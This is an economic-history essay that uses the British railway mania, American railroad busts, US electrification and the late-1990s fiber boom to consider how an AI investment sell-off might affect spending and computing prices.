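Each new line needed an act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters submitted 63 applications in 1843, 199 in 1844 and 562 in 1845, according to *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012). Many more projects never reached the application stage.

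Investors could buy into a project by depositing 10 percent of a share's face value, and they owed the rest in installments, known as calls, during construction. For example, a share with a face value of £50 required a £5 deposit. If investors came to expect the fully paid share to be worth £55, the buyer could sell for £10, doubling their money. If they expected it to be worth £40, the buyer had lost the deposit and still owed £45 for a share worth £40. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this leverage let companies finance many schemes at once and that the later calls pushed share prices down.

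Two lists that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846 show that investors pledged about £205 million to railway schemes, equal to 38 percent of Britain's GDP in 1845. They had paid only about a tenth of that in deposits, and they never had to pay the full amount because Parliament rejected some of the schemes.

### Spending peaked two years after share prices

Shares in established railways rose 72 percent from January 1843 to their peak on August 8, 1845. That autumn, potato blight appeared, the Bank of England raised interest rates, and investors began to realize how many lines promoters were planning. By the end of November, prices had fallen 18 percent. They held steady through 1846 and then declined for years.

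Construction followed a different schedule. The table uses figures from Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, and compares investment with national GDP.

| Year | Miles authorized | Investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 4.5 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 5.0 |
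| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 9.8 |
| 1849 | – | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 11.4 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 12.7 |

Railway share prices peaked in 1845, but railway investment peaked in 1847. According to Odlyzko, railways then took half of all British investment, and about twice as many people were building them as were serving in the British Army. Parliament authorized its record mileage in 1846, after the first crash, because promoters had submitted those plans by November 1845. A company usually needed about a year to start work and several more to finish. Shareholders were liable for further payments on their shares when the company demanded them, and once they had paid for half a line, completing it for a small return seemed better than abandoning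 it. Even so, companies had opened only a little more than half of the newly authorized mileage by 1852.

The financial crisis of 1847 barely interrupted construction. Merchants and banks failed that autumn, and many people blamed railway companies' calls on shareholders for driving up interest rates. The panic eased after the government told the Bank of England to break a legal limit and supply more money. Railway investment fell by only a quarter the next year. The larger cuts came later, as companies finished their lines and had few new ones to start.

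British railway investment grew 2.06-fold a year from 1844 to 1847. A forecaster who extended that trend in 1847 would have predicted £187 million for 1849, about a third of GDP, but the actual figure was £24.8 million. Spending then stayed near £10 million a year through the 1850s, while the economy grew.

A similar delay could follow the AI sell-off of autumn 2026. A large data center takes about two years to build, so capex could stay high into 2028 even if investors had already turned against new projects. But a cloud company can cancel chip orders more easily than a railway subscriber could escape a call for further payment on shares, and abandoning a half-finished data center loses less money if its chips haven't arrived.

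### How a 7 percent return became 2.5 percent

Someone who bought established railway shares at the peak and held them until the end of 1850 lost 44 percent, even with dividends included. Someone who bought in January 1843 gained 7 percent over the eight years, while shares in other large companies gained 57 percent. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that rose from £50 to £120 each, then fell to £20 by late 1849.

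Lines authorized during the mania were much worse investments than earlier ones. An inquiry into Brontë's railway found that the parts authorized before the mania earned 7.0 percent on their capital, while those authorized in 1845 earned 0.6 percent and those authorized in 1846 earned less than 0.1 percent.

Odlyzko traces the poor returns to three errors, none of which would have been fatal alone. Official plans projected profits of about 7 percent of capital, with operating expenses taking 40 percent of revenue. A line planned to cost £100 therefore needed revenue of £11.67. In practice, construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower, and operating expenses took half of revenue. With revenue 35 percent below plan, the same line would take in £7.58 and make a profit of £3.79, a return of 2.5 percent on the £150 it actually cost to build.

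### Whether investors could have known

Odlyzko argues that investors ignored readily available evidence. By late 1845 they were planning to put £200 million to £400 million into railways and hoping for a return of 10 percent a year. Even if expenses took only a third of revenue, the industry would have needed revenue of £30 million to £60 million a year by about 1850. Its revenue in 1845 was £6.1 million.

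A simple calculation could have shown how unlikely this was. Tax records indicated that stagecoaches in England and Wales had provided about 358 million passenger-miles of travel in 1834. In the 1830s, forecasters had predicted railway traffic quite accurately by doubling the coach traffic on a route. Twice the coach traffic, at two old pence a mile, would bring in about £6 million, and freight at its 1845 proportion would raise the total to about £9 million. The companies' forecasts added up to at least £24 million, partly because rival lines counted the same passengers. AI developers could make the same mistake if each one forecasts a large share of the same market.

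But the calculation was too pessimistic. Railways earned £14.4 million in 1851, 60 percent more than the calculation had implied, because the economy kept growing and freight grew especially fast. Odlyzko also considers the evidence conclusive only from mid-1846, almost a year after the peak. His argument is therefore better at explaining why shareholders kept paying for construction than why they bought at the highest prices.

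Gareth Campbell and John Turner, who study financial history, dispute the popular view that foolish amateurs drove the boom. They find that women and clergymen supplied about 1 percent of the capital in the parliamentary lists, while merchants supplied 31 percent. At least 31 percent of the Scottish subscribers already owned bank shares. Less experienced investors did worse on average, but railway directors and promoters did no better than other experienced investors. This counts against the accountant Rob Bryer's theory, discussed in *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003), that wealthy Londoners used the mania to swindle the provincial middle class.

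The lists probably understate the role of small investors. The 1846 list leaves out anyone who pledged less than £2,000, and neither list includes people who bought shares from the original subscribers. Experienced investors can also judge badly, and Campbell and Turner do not directly address whether the mania was a bubble.

Campbell's separate study of prices tested whether railway shares were overpriced. In August 1845, established railways paid an average dividend of 3.15 percent of their share price, while other companies paid 4.26 percent. Investors could reasonably accept less if they expected railway dividends to grow, and those dividends did grow until July 1847. Campbell compared the two groups in each of 417 weeks, allowing for size and risk, and railways looked significantly overpriced in 80. That number fell to zero after adjusting for how dividends changed over the next two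 years, but was 41 when the adjustment covered six years. Campbell concludes that investors were rational but shortsighted.

This method assumes that investors correctly foresaw two years of dividends, which nobody can verify. It also works only for railways that already paid dividends, while most of the new money went into lines that didn't yet exist. For those, Campbell can show only that shares were priced lower relative to the capital invested than shares in established lines.

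The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Experienced merchants could value next year's dividend sensibly and still fail to consider how much traffic there would be once every line had opened. AI investors who correctly forecast revenue for 2027 could make the same mistake about 2030, so their skill is weak evidence that the spending will pay off.

### The American boom and the panic of 1873

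The American rail network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts peak construction spending at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of US GDP. Companies built competing lines and built others through thinly populated areas. In the fall of 1872, fewer than a third of the country's 350 railroads paid their shareholders anything.

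American railroads borrowed more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds, many of them to Europeans. After France and Prussia went to war in 1870, European investors became less willing to buy them. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, but by early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railroad his own bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time. On September 18, New York banks refused him further credit and his bank closed.

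The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had almost ended. Ahamed estimates that the panic set the network back by five years. Further booms peaked in 1881 and 1893, and both ended in busts.

Railroad spending stopped sooner in the United States than in Britain because the companies raised money differently. British shareholders had already promised the money and had to keep paying after share prices fell. American railroads had to sell new bonds to keep building, so construction ended soon after buyers disappeared. Ahamed worries that AI companies are becoming more like the American railroads as they borrow more. A hyperscaler that pays for data centers from its own cash flow can finish them, while a smaller company that needs a new loan for each stage may have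 to stop halfway.

### Freight charges through two busts

The relevant unit costs for railways are the cost of building a mile of line and the cost of carrying a ton of freight one mile. Building hardly got cheaper. By Odlyzko's figures, British companies had invested about £36,000 for each mile open in 1845, £37,000 in 1850 and £33,000 in 1860. So when spending collapsed, the number of new miles built collapsed too. If AI spending fell, the amount of new computation might fall less sharply, because each dollar buys more computation every year.

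Rail freight became cheaper for customers. The average American charge was roughly 1.9 cents per ton-mile in 1870, 1.2 cents in 1880, 0.94 cents in 1890 and 0.73 cents in 1900. It fell by more than 4 percent a year in the decade that included the panic of 1873, and by about 2.5 percent a year in each of the next two. During the bust that began in 1893, it fell from about 0.88 cents to 0.80 cents in four years, close to its usual pace.

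Much of this was general deflation. American wholesale prices fell by about a quarter during the 1870s, so freight became only about 16 percent cheaper relative to other goods. From 1893 to 1897, wholesale prices fell slightly faster than freight charges. But wholesale prices ended the 1890s about where they had started, so almost all of the decade's decline in freight charges was real.

These charges are also prices, not costs. Once a railroad has built its line, one more train costs little to run, so competing lines with too little traffic will cut their rates to whatever covers fuel and wages. Some of shippers' savings after 1873 came at the expense of bondholders who were no longer receiving interest. Steel rails and heavier trains also lowered the real cost, but average charges don't show how much of the savings came from lower costs and how much from rate cutting.

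In Britain, fares fell during the boom. From 1843 to 1846, first-class passengers on the ten largest railways rose 33 percent, second-class 68 percent and third-class 187 percent, while total passenger receipts rose only 41 percent. Receipts grew more slowly than passenger numbers partly because people chose cheaper seats.

Freight charges support the hypothesis that unit prices keep falling through a bust, but they fell slowly. At 2.5 percent a year, a price takes about 27 years to halve. The cost of computation halves in about two years if price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, so an AI forecast depends much more than a railway forecast on whether prices keep falling at the same rate.

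### Does a crash have to come first?

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that busts are a normal stage in the spread of a technology. She divides each technological revolution into two periods. In the first, installation, speculators fund far more new infrastructure than customers can yet use. A crash follows, and governments and businesses change their rules and habits. In the second, deployment, companies outside the new industry learn to use the infrastructure, and its benefits spread through the economy. Alhambra Partners, an investment adviser, applies the same sequence to AI in its newsletter, *Weekly Market Pulse*.

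Britain in the 1840s is one of the best cases for Perez's theory. She places the turning point around 1848 to 1850, just before a quarter-century of strong growth. Railway freight revenue rose from £6.2 million in 1850 to £14.2 million in 1860, while investment was far lower than in the 1840s.

People were already using the railways before the crash. Total railway revenue doubled in the five years from 1845 to 1850, while share prices were falling and companies were still building, then took ten years to double again. Use grew fastest while the two periods overlapped, although the theory treats them as largely separate.

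Repeated manias are harder to fit into Perez's theory. Britain had one in the 1830s, one in the 1840s and another in the 1860s. The third added about as much mileage as the second, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022). The United States had three booms and busts in under 30 years. Perez can answer that the theory describes whole groups of technologies and allows for later booms as they spread to new countries. This defense is fair, but a forecaster still cannot tell in advance whether a given crash is the turning point or one of several.

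Historians of bubbles also question whether manias build infrastructure well. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, quotes the historian William Quinn as saying that Britain's speculative boom left a badly designed network that still causes problems, while much of Europe planned its railways centrally. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the British process was wasteful but thinks central planners in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because nearly everyone misunderstood how traffic would grow. Neither argument implies that a country needed a crash that ruined investors to get a network, since governments elsewhere helped pay for railways.

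### Rails that waited for their customers

Shareholders paid for most of the British network, and its users received most of the benefit. People who had lent to the railways or bought preference shares, which had first claim on dividends, usually did well. Other industries have had a similar split between investors and users. Harford cites an estimate by Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations from 1948 to 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

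The lines lasted long enough for demand to catch up. Revenue per mile fell 27 percent from 1845 to 1848 and did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. In 1846 the merchant and member of Parliament James Morrison predicted that railways might earn £28 million a year in profit within 20 or 30 years, on capital of £560 million. Both figures proved right by 1875. Investors in the mania were wrong mainly about timing, since they had counted on profits of that size by about 1850.

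AI chips typically last three to six years, so after a delay like the one that followed 1873, most of the chips bought during the boom would be worn out or retired. Buildings and power connections would still be useful, but they cost less than the chips.

One advantage of chips over rails is that their replacements get cheaper. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, a company that lost all its chips after five years could buy the same computing power for less than a fifth of the original price. British railway companies in 1850 could keep using what they had built, but they could not rebuild the same lines for much less. After an AI bust, the surviving capacity would matter less than whether chipmakers had kept improving their products while orders were low.

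## Electrification in the United States

Electricity is a closer match for computing than railways are, because electricity got cheaper while the cost of building a mile of railway hardly fell. American electricity prices fell for most of the period from 1882 to 1970, even though a financial collapse in 1932 ruined investors in one of the largest power groups. The decline ended after the engineering gains behind it ran out.

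### Half a century of building

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York opened in 1882 with 59 customers, who paid about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many cities soon had small stations, but each could serve only a few blocks, because low-voltage direct current loses too much energy in the wires. Engineers can easily raise the voltage of alternating current, which reduces the losses. In 1896 a hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls began sending alternating current to Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

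Generating capacity grew about 12 percent a year from 1901 to 1932, a more than 30-fold increase. The share of homes using electricity rose from 8 percent in 1907 to 67 percent in 1932. The table shows average fuel use and household electricity prices, not adjusted for inflation. Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity.

| Year | Fuel per kilowatt-hour (Btu) | Efficiency | Household price per kilowatt-hour |
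|---|---|---|---|
| 1882 (Pearl Street) | 138,000 | 2.5% | 24 cents |
| 1902 | 92,500 | 3.7% | about 17 cents |
| 1932 | 20,700 | 16.5% | 5.6 cents |
| 1941 | 18,600 | 18.3% | 3.7 cents |

Consumer prices rose by about 60 percent from 1900 to 1932, so electricity became about 80 percent cheaper relative to other goods, a decline of 5 percent a year. That is half the average yearly decline in solar panel prices from 1980 to 2013, but the decline in electricity prices lasted much longer.

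### Larger turbines, hotter steam and busier plants

Early power stations used steam engines, in which steam pushes pistons back and forth, rather than turbines, in which steam spins a set of blades. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that turbines cost less than steam engines for the same power, and that their unit cost fell faster as they got larger. They also spun much faster, so they could drive cheaper generators. By about 1917, turbines had become the main type. The largest units in the Chicago area grew from 5 megawatts in 1903 to 50 megawatts after the First World War, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group.

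Hotter steam saved fuel. The highest efficiency that any heat engine can reach is

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Yeh and Rubin (2007), in *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves*, report that the hottest steam was about 500°F in 1900 and 1,100°F in the 1950s. If the cold side is at 100°F, the theoretical maximum rises from 42 to 64 percent. Higher pressure helps too, because water then boils at a higher temperature and takes in more of its heat while hot.

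The efficiency of the best plants rose fivefold, from 8 percent in 1900 to 40 percent in 1960, while the theoretical maximum rose only about 1.5-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from wasting less of the available energy, and engineers could not keep repeating it.

Power companies also lowered their cost per kilowatt-hour by selling to customers who needed electricity at different times. Electricity is hard to store, so a company needs enough capacity for its busiest hour. Suppose a 100-kilowatt plant has fixed costs of $50 a day. If it runs at full power for five hours each evening to supply lighting, it sells 500 kilowatt-hours at a fixed cost of 10 cents each. If factories also use all 100 kilowatts for eight hours during the day, it sells 1,300 kilowatt-hours and the fixed cost of each falls to 3.8 cents. *Steam Revolution* (2024) points out that electric motors gave power companies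 the daytime customers they needed to balance lighting at night.

When Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary, took over Chicago Edison in 1892, about 20 stations served 5,000 customers in a city of a million people. According to PBS, Insull charged customers different prices depending on when they used power and looked for buyers outside the busy evening hours. His motto, quoted in the Encyclopedia of Chicago, was that "low rates may mean good business." Lower prices attracted more customers, who kept larger plants busier, which lowered costs again.

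### Why factories gained so little at first

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use. According to Devine, turning the shafts alone used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

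The first factories to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This let managers switch off idle departments and arrange buildings more freely. Later, manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts, but this became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

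Electrified factories gained much more from redesigning their layout than from saving energy. Driving machines in groups typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the total cost fell by less than 1 percent. With no shafts in the way, managers could place machines in the order of the work, and cranes could move materials overhead. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports that output often rose 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from early adopters and may overstate the typical gain.

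The productivity figures follow a similar delay. The table uses Devine's data for American manufacturing, with productivity in 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew 1.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1919, while electricity went from a rarity to the main source of factory power. Growth in output per hour then rose to 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also rose.

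Factories had good reasons to wait. Few owners wanted to scrap working equipment, so new plants adopted the new layout first. One shoe factory in Maine still used an electrically driven line shaft in 1962. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines around motors, and cheap power from utilities arrived late. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 percent of it.

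The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous by comparing it with the slow effect of computers on productivity. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), he estimates that manufacturing productivity grew five percentage points a year faster in 1919–1929 than in the previous decade, and links about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he argues that a technology with very broad uses needs new equipment, skills, organizations and laws, which typically take decades to develop.

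Crocker's figures also suggest that electricity was only part of the explanation. Output per hour rose 72 percent in the 1920s. Even if every factory had gained 30 percent from redesign in that decade, redesign would account for less than half of the increase on a log scale. Mass production methods were also spreading at the time. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) tested David's idea that electricity indirectly raised productivity across many industries and rejected it. This result challenges David's idea, but not Devine's account of how factories changed.

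If companies have to reorganize their work before they gain much from AI, their spending on it may grow more slowly than developers expect. Power companies could wait for their customers to reorganize, because power plants lasted for decades and lighting already brought in revenue. But the owner of an AI chip has three to six years to earn back its cost.

### Holding companies and borrowed money

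Small power companies needed more money and expertise than they could find locally. From about 1910, they got both from holding companies, which owned shares in the operating companies that ran power plants and wires. The nonprofit Corporation for National Research Initiatives credits holding companies with stabilizing weak utilities and, in effect, standardizing their equipment. By the late 1920s, the 16 largest groups controlled more than three-quarters of American electricity generation.

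Many holding companies belonged to other holding companies, with as many as ten layers in some groups. Each layer could borrow against the shares it owned. In a hypothetical case, an operating company has $100 million of plant and borrowed 60 percent of the money to buy it. A holding company buys all of the operating company's shares, also with 60 percent borrowed money, and a top company buys the holding company in the same way. All debt pays 6 percent interest, and each company pays all its profit to its shareholders.

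| Company | Debt | Shareholders' money | Return if the plant earns $8 million | Return if it earns $10 million | Return if it earns $5.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | $60 million | $40 million | 11% | 16% | 5% |
| Holding company | $24 million | $16 million | 19% | 31% | 4% |
| Top company | $9.6 million | $6.4 million | 37% | 69% | 0% |

The top company's shareholders control $100 million of plant with an investment of $6.4 million. When the plant's earnings rise by a quarter, their return almost doubles. When earnings fall 30 percent, they get nothing, although the operating company still earns a profit and can pay all of its own interest. A 6.4 percent fall in the value of the plant would wipe out their investment.

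Demand for electricity held up fairly well in the Depression. Generation fell 14 percent from 1929 to 1932, while industrial production fell by nearly half. Insull's companies supplied about one-eighth of the country's power in 1931, but his holding companies had several layers of debt and could not survive even a moderate fall in earnings and share prices. They collapsed in 1932, which hurt more than a million owners of their stocks and bonds. EBSCO's *Insull Utilities Trusts Collapse Prompts New Federal Regulation* blames questionable corporate governance as well as the Depression.

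Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which required extensive financial disclosure and put the groups under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress repealed the law in 2005 (Congressional Research Service, *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*).

The collapse ruined investors without shutting down the power stations. Commonwealth Edison, Insull's operating company in Chicago, went on supplying the city.

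### Cheaper power through the Depression

Unlike computing, electricity had a well-established price trend by 1929, so its record in the Depression is a fairer test of whether a bust interrupts such a trend. Household electricity prices fell from 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1932 to 3.73 cents in 1941. Relative to other consumer prices, they fell about 5 percent a year, the same as the average since 1900.

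The first years of the crisis were probably worse for customers. Consumer prices fell by about a fifth from 1929 to 1932, but state commissions set most electricity rates, and rates set this way rarely change that fast. Electricity may therefore have become more expensive relative to other goods.

Construction slowed far more than the price decline did. Capacity grew about 12 percent a year on average from 1901 to 1932, but less than 2.5 percent a year from 1932 to 1941. Federal and other public projects, such as the large western dams, supplied half of the new capacity, so private companies added capacity at only about a tenth of the earlier average percentage rate. Some of the slowdown may have begun before 1929, since the 12 percent average covers three decades.

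Average plant efficiency also improved more slowly. The electricity generated per unit of fuel grew 5 percent a year from 1902 to 1932, but only 1.2 percent a year from 1932 to 1941. The best new plants were much more efficient than average. Yeh and Rubin report that stronger metals allowed steam temperatures of 925°F in the mid-1930s, which raised efficiency to 26 percent. But most customers still got their power from older plants because companies built so few new ones.

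Prices kept falling at the old rate largely because existing plants were used more heavily. Generation grew more than 8 percent a year from 1932 to 1941, and by 1941 each unit of capacity produced about 1.6 times as much electricity as in 1932. The heavier use spread fixed costs over more sales, as in Insull's business. The federal government also sold its hydroelectric power at the lowest price that covered its costs. Neither source of savings could continue indefinitely, because plants have a maximum output and good dam sites are limited.

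A slump in AI spending could have a similar effect for a few years if customers found more uses for chips developers had already bought.

### Were the 1930s a decade of progress?

The economist Alexander Field argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that technology advanced faster in the Depression years of 1929 to 1941 than in any comparable period of American history. He measures this by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. For electric utilities, it grew 2.5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929 and 5.6 percent a year from 1929 to 1941.

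Unemployment was 3.2 percent in 1929 and still 9.9 percent in 1941. Field ends the period in 1941 anyway because unemployment was above 14 percent in both 1937 and 1940, and a comparison that ended deeper in a slump could make progress look too slow. But electricity output rose much faster than capacity, so some of the acceleration at utilities reflects fuller use of old plants instead of better technology.

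Field estimates that productivity in the private economy outside farming grew 2.3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0 percent in the 1920s. A later article, *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), raises the estimate to almost 3 percent. Bakker and colleagues estimate only 1.9 percent for the private economy, mainly because they attribute more of the growth to a better-educated workforce. By their estimates, productivity grew faster after the Second World War, at 2.0 percent a year from 1948 to 1960 and 2.2 percent from 1960 to 1973. But 1.9 percent is still well above their average of 1.3 percent for 1899 to 1941, so both sides find rapid progress in the 1930s and disagree about whether it was the fastest on record.

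*Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) attributes 83 percent of productivity growth in the 1920s to manufacturing, but only 48 percent in the Depression, when utilities, transport and distribution contributed more. Factories had thus made their largest gains before the 1929 crash, which doesn't fit well with Perez's theory that broad benefits come after a crash.

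Field's evidence on research is more relevant to AI. Manufacturers employed 6,274 research staff in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Companies founded slightly more laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936 than from 1919 to 1928. Research budgets therefore need not shrink when investment in factories collapses, which weakens the objection that chips would stop improving if AI spending leveled off. However, these laboratories served many industries, and some were developing new products such as nylon, while research on AI chips depends more heavily on one group of customers.

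### The end of efficiency gains

After the war, average plant efficiency rose again, from about 23 percent in 1950 to 32 percent in 1960, but by 1970 it was only 32.5 percent. If it had kept rising by the same proportion each decade, it would have reached 44 percent in 1970 and 61 percent in 1980, close to the theoretical maximum for the hottest steam in use.

Utilities had tried to continue the trend with supercritical boilers. These work at such high pressure, above about 3,200 pounds per square inch, that water turns to steam without boiling. Yeh and Rubin report that 70 percent of the large units that American utilities ordered in 1962 and 1963 were supercritical. Steam in these boilers could reach 1,150°F, but heating it to 1,150°F instead of 1,100°F raises a plant's theoretical maximum efficiency only from 64 to 65 percent.

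In the late 1960s and early 1970s, boiler tubes began to weaken and deform under these conditions, and deposits from boiler walls damaged turbines. For many utilities, repairs and replacement power cost more than the fuel savings. By the early 1980s they had largely gone back to cooler, lower-pressure boilers, and the best new plants were less efficient than the best plant of 1960.

Making units bigger also stopped helping. The largest boilers produced 25 times as much steam in 1972 as in 1940, but bigger units had become harder to keep running. Each step had brought several benefits at once until a material reached its limit, much as with Dennard's rules for transistors.

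In *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry*, Richard Hirsh, a historian of technology, argues that this stall was central to the industry's decline. According to Blackwell's summary of the book, earlier gains had helped utilities absorb rising costs, and without them the companies could not cope with the economic and regulatory pressures of the 1970s. Most managers failed to recognize the problem or did not want to believe it. *Forward into the Past* (1992) likewise finds that labor productivity and fuel efficiency advanced rapidly only until the late 1960s.

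Electricity prices rose 11 percent a year in the 1970s, faster than inflation. Oil, gas and coal prices also soared, so the stall can't explain all of the increase. Yeh and Rubin cite research that attributes most of the increase in the real cost of building coal plants to new environmental, health and safety rules. Better technology might have offset some of these costs, as it had before.

Utilities nevertheless kept building as if the old growth would return, because decades of falling prices and steady growth had made their forecasts look safe. Demand growth slowed to just over 4 percent a year in the 1970s, while capacity grew 6 percent a year. Utilities ordered 131 nuclear units from 1971 to 1974 and canceled 63 between 1975 and 1980.

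Engineers in Europe and Japan, where coal was more expensive, later made supercritical plants reliable with better materials. Their best plants reached efficiencies of 42 to 44 percent in the 1990s. The metals and fuel prices of the time had therefore limited American plants before physics did. But extrapolating the trend of the 1950s would have put the average American plant at 44 percent in 1970, and that was still close to the world record 25 years later.

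## The optical fiber boom and bust of 1996 to 2002

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet carriers built for growth that had lasted about two years, compared with decades for American utilities in the 1970s. They buried millions of miles of optical fiber, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light, and paid for much of it with borrowed money. This boom resembles the AI boom more closely than railways or electrification do, because the carriers were also buying digital equipment whose unit cost was falling fast.

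### A new law and many new carriers

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition and required the companies that owned local lines to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Many new local carriers formed to use these lines, while other companies built long-distance fiber networks. Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* counts four companies with nationwide fiber networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. Fiber routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. By then 20 long-distance carriers served Chicago, up from about five a decade earlier.

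Each company had good reason to build a large network. A network linking 20 cities connects 190 pairs of cities, while two separate ten-city networks connect only 90 pairs in total. Companies also raced to finish before their rivals, so many dug along the same routes.

Most new carriers had little revenue and depended on bonds, new shares and loans from their equipment suppliers. By late 2000 Lucent, a leading American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. Lucent could record a sale at once, although the carrier still had to find customers before it could pay. If the carrier failed, Lucent lost both the loan and the future orders. Winstar, a new carrier that had borrowed heavily from Lucent, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

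*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to changes in both technology and regulation. The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom?* puts more of the blame for the bust on the Federal Communications Commission, which it says drew too many companies into the market by giving them cheap access to existing networks. That argument fits the local carriers better than the long-distance carriers, which built their own fiber and had the largest rise and fall in spending.

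### Doubling every hundred days

Many of these plans relied on a claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces the claim to UUNet, an internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom. A 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist, and a 1998 Commerce Department report repeated the figure. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it routinely counted the capacity of its lines as traffic. WorldCom denied intending to mislead anyone.

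The claim had been roughly true for a short time. *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimates that American internet backbones, the main long-distance links, carried 16 terabytes in December 1994 and 1,500 in December 1996, so traffic doubled every 112 days. Web browsers and flat monthly fees had just brought the general public online.

The surge in traffic was over before most people heard of it. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) found that traffic was about doubling each year. They also noted that Inktomi's data ended in 1996.

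Traffic that doubles every hundred days grows 2<sup>3.65</sup>-fold, or about 12.6-fold, in a year. If it only doubles each year, a plan based on the claim overestimates traffic by a factor of 6.3 after one year and 39 after two. The table extends the claim from December 1996 and compares it with Odlyzko's estimates.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it doubled every 100 days |
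|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 468 million |

As with the railways, a short calculation would have exposed the error. Odlyzko calculates in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of the world's 500 million internet users (a generous count) would have accounted for about 1.5 million bits per second of backbone traffic, day and night. Most people had modems that could transmit at most 28,000 bits per second, and they usually used them for less than an hour a day.

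The claim survived partly because most carriers did not publish their traffic, so outsiders had little to check it against. If true, it would also explain how so many networks on the same routes could all make money, since the number of competitors would hardly matter if demand exceeded the supply of fiber. James Crowe, the head of the fiber company Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and cited this as proof that supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

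Even a company with a realistic forecast could fail because others believed the claim. Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, planned for demand to double each year. It expected rivals to have trouble getting cable, ships and permits, but many entered the market, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002.

### More data through each fiber

Before 1996, each fiber carried a single beam of laser light. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends several beams down the same fiber, each with a slightly different wavelength, or color. The beams barely interfere, and filters at the far end separate them, so each color works as an independent channel. A carrier can add channels by changing the equipment at the ends of a line and the amplifiers along it, without burying more cable.

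According to Doms, the best systems in 1996 carried eight channels of 2.5 gigabits per second each, or 20 gigabits per second in total. By 2000 they carried 160 channels and 400 gigabits per second. Capacity per fiber grew 20-fold in those four years, or 2.1-fold a year, while traffic grew between 13-fold and 23-fold. On average, better equipment could therefore have carried roughly all of the new traffic on the fiber already in the ground.

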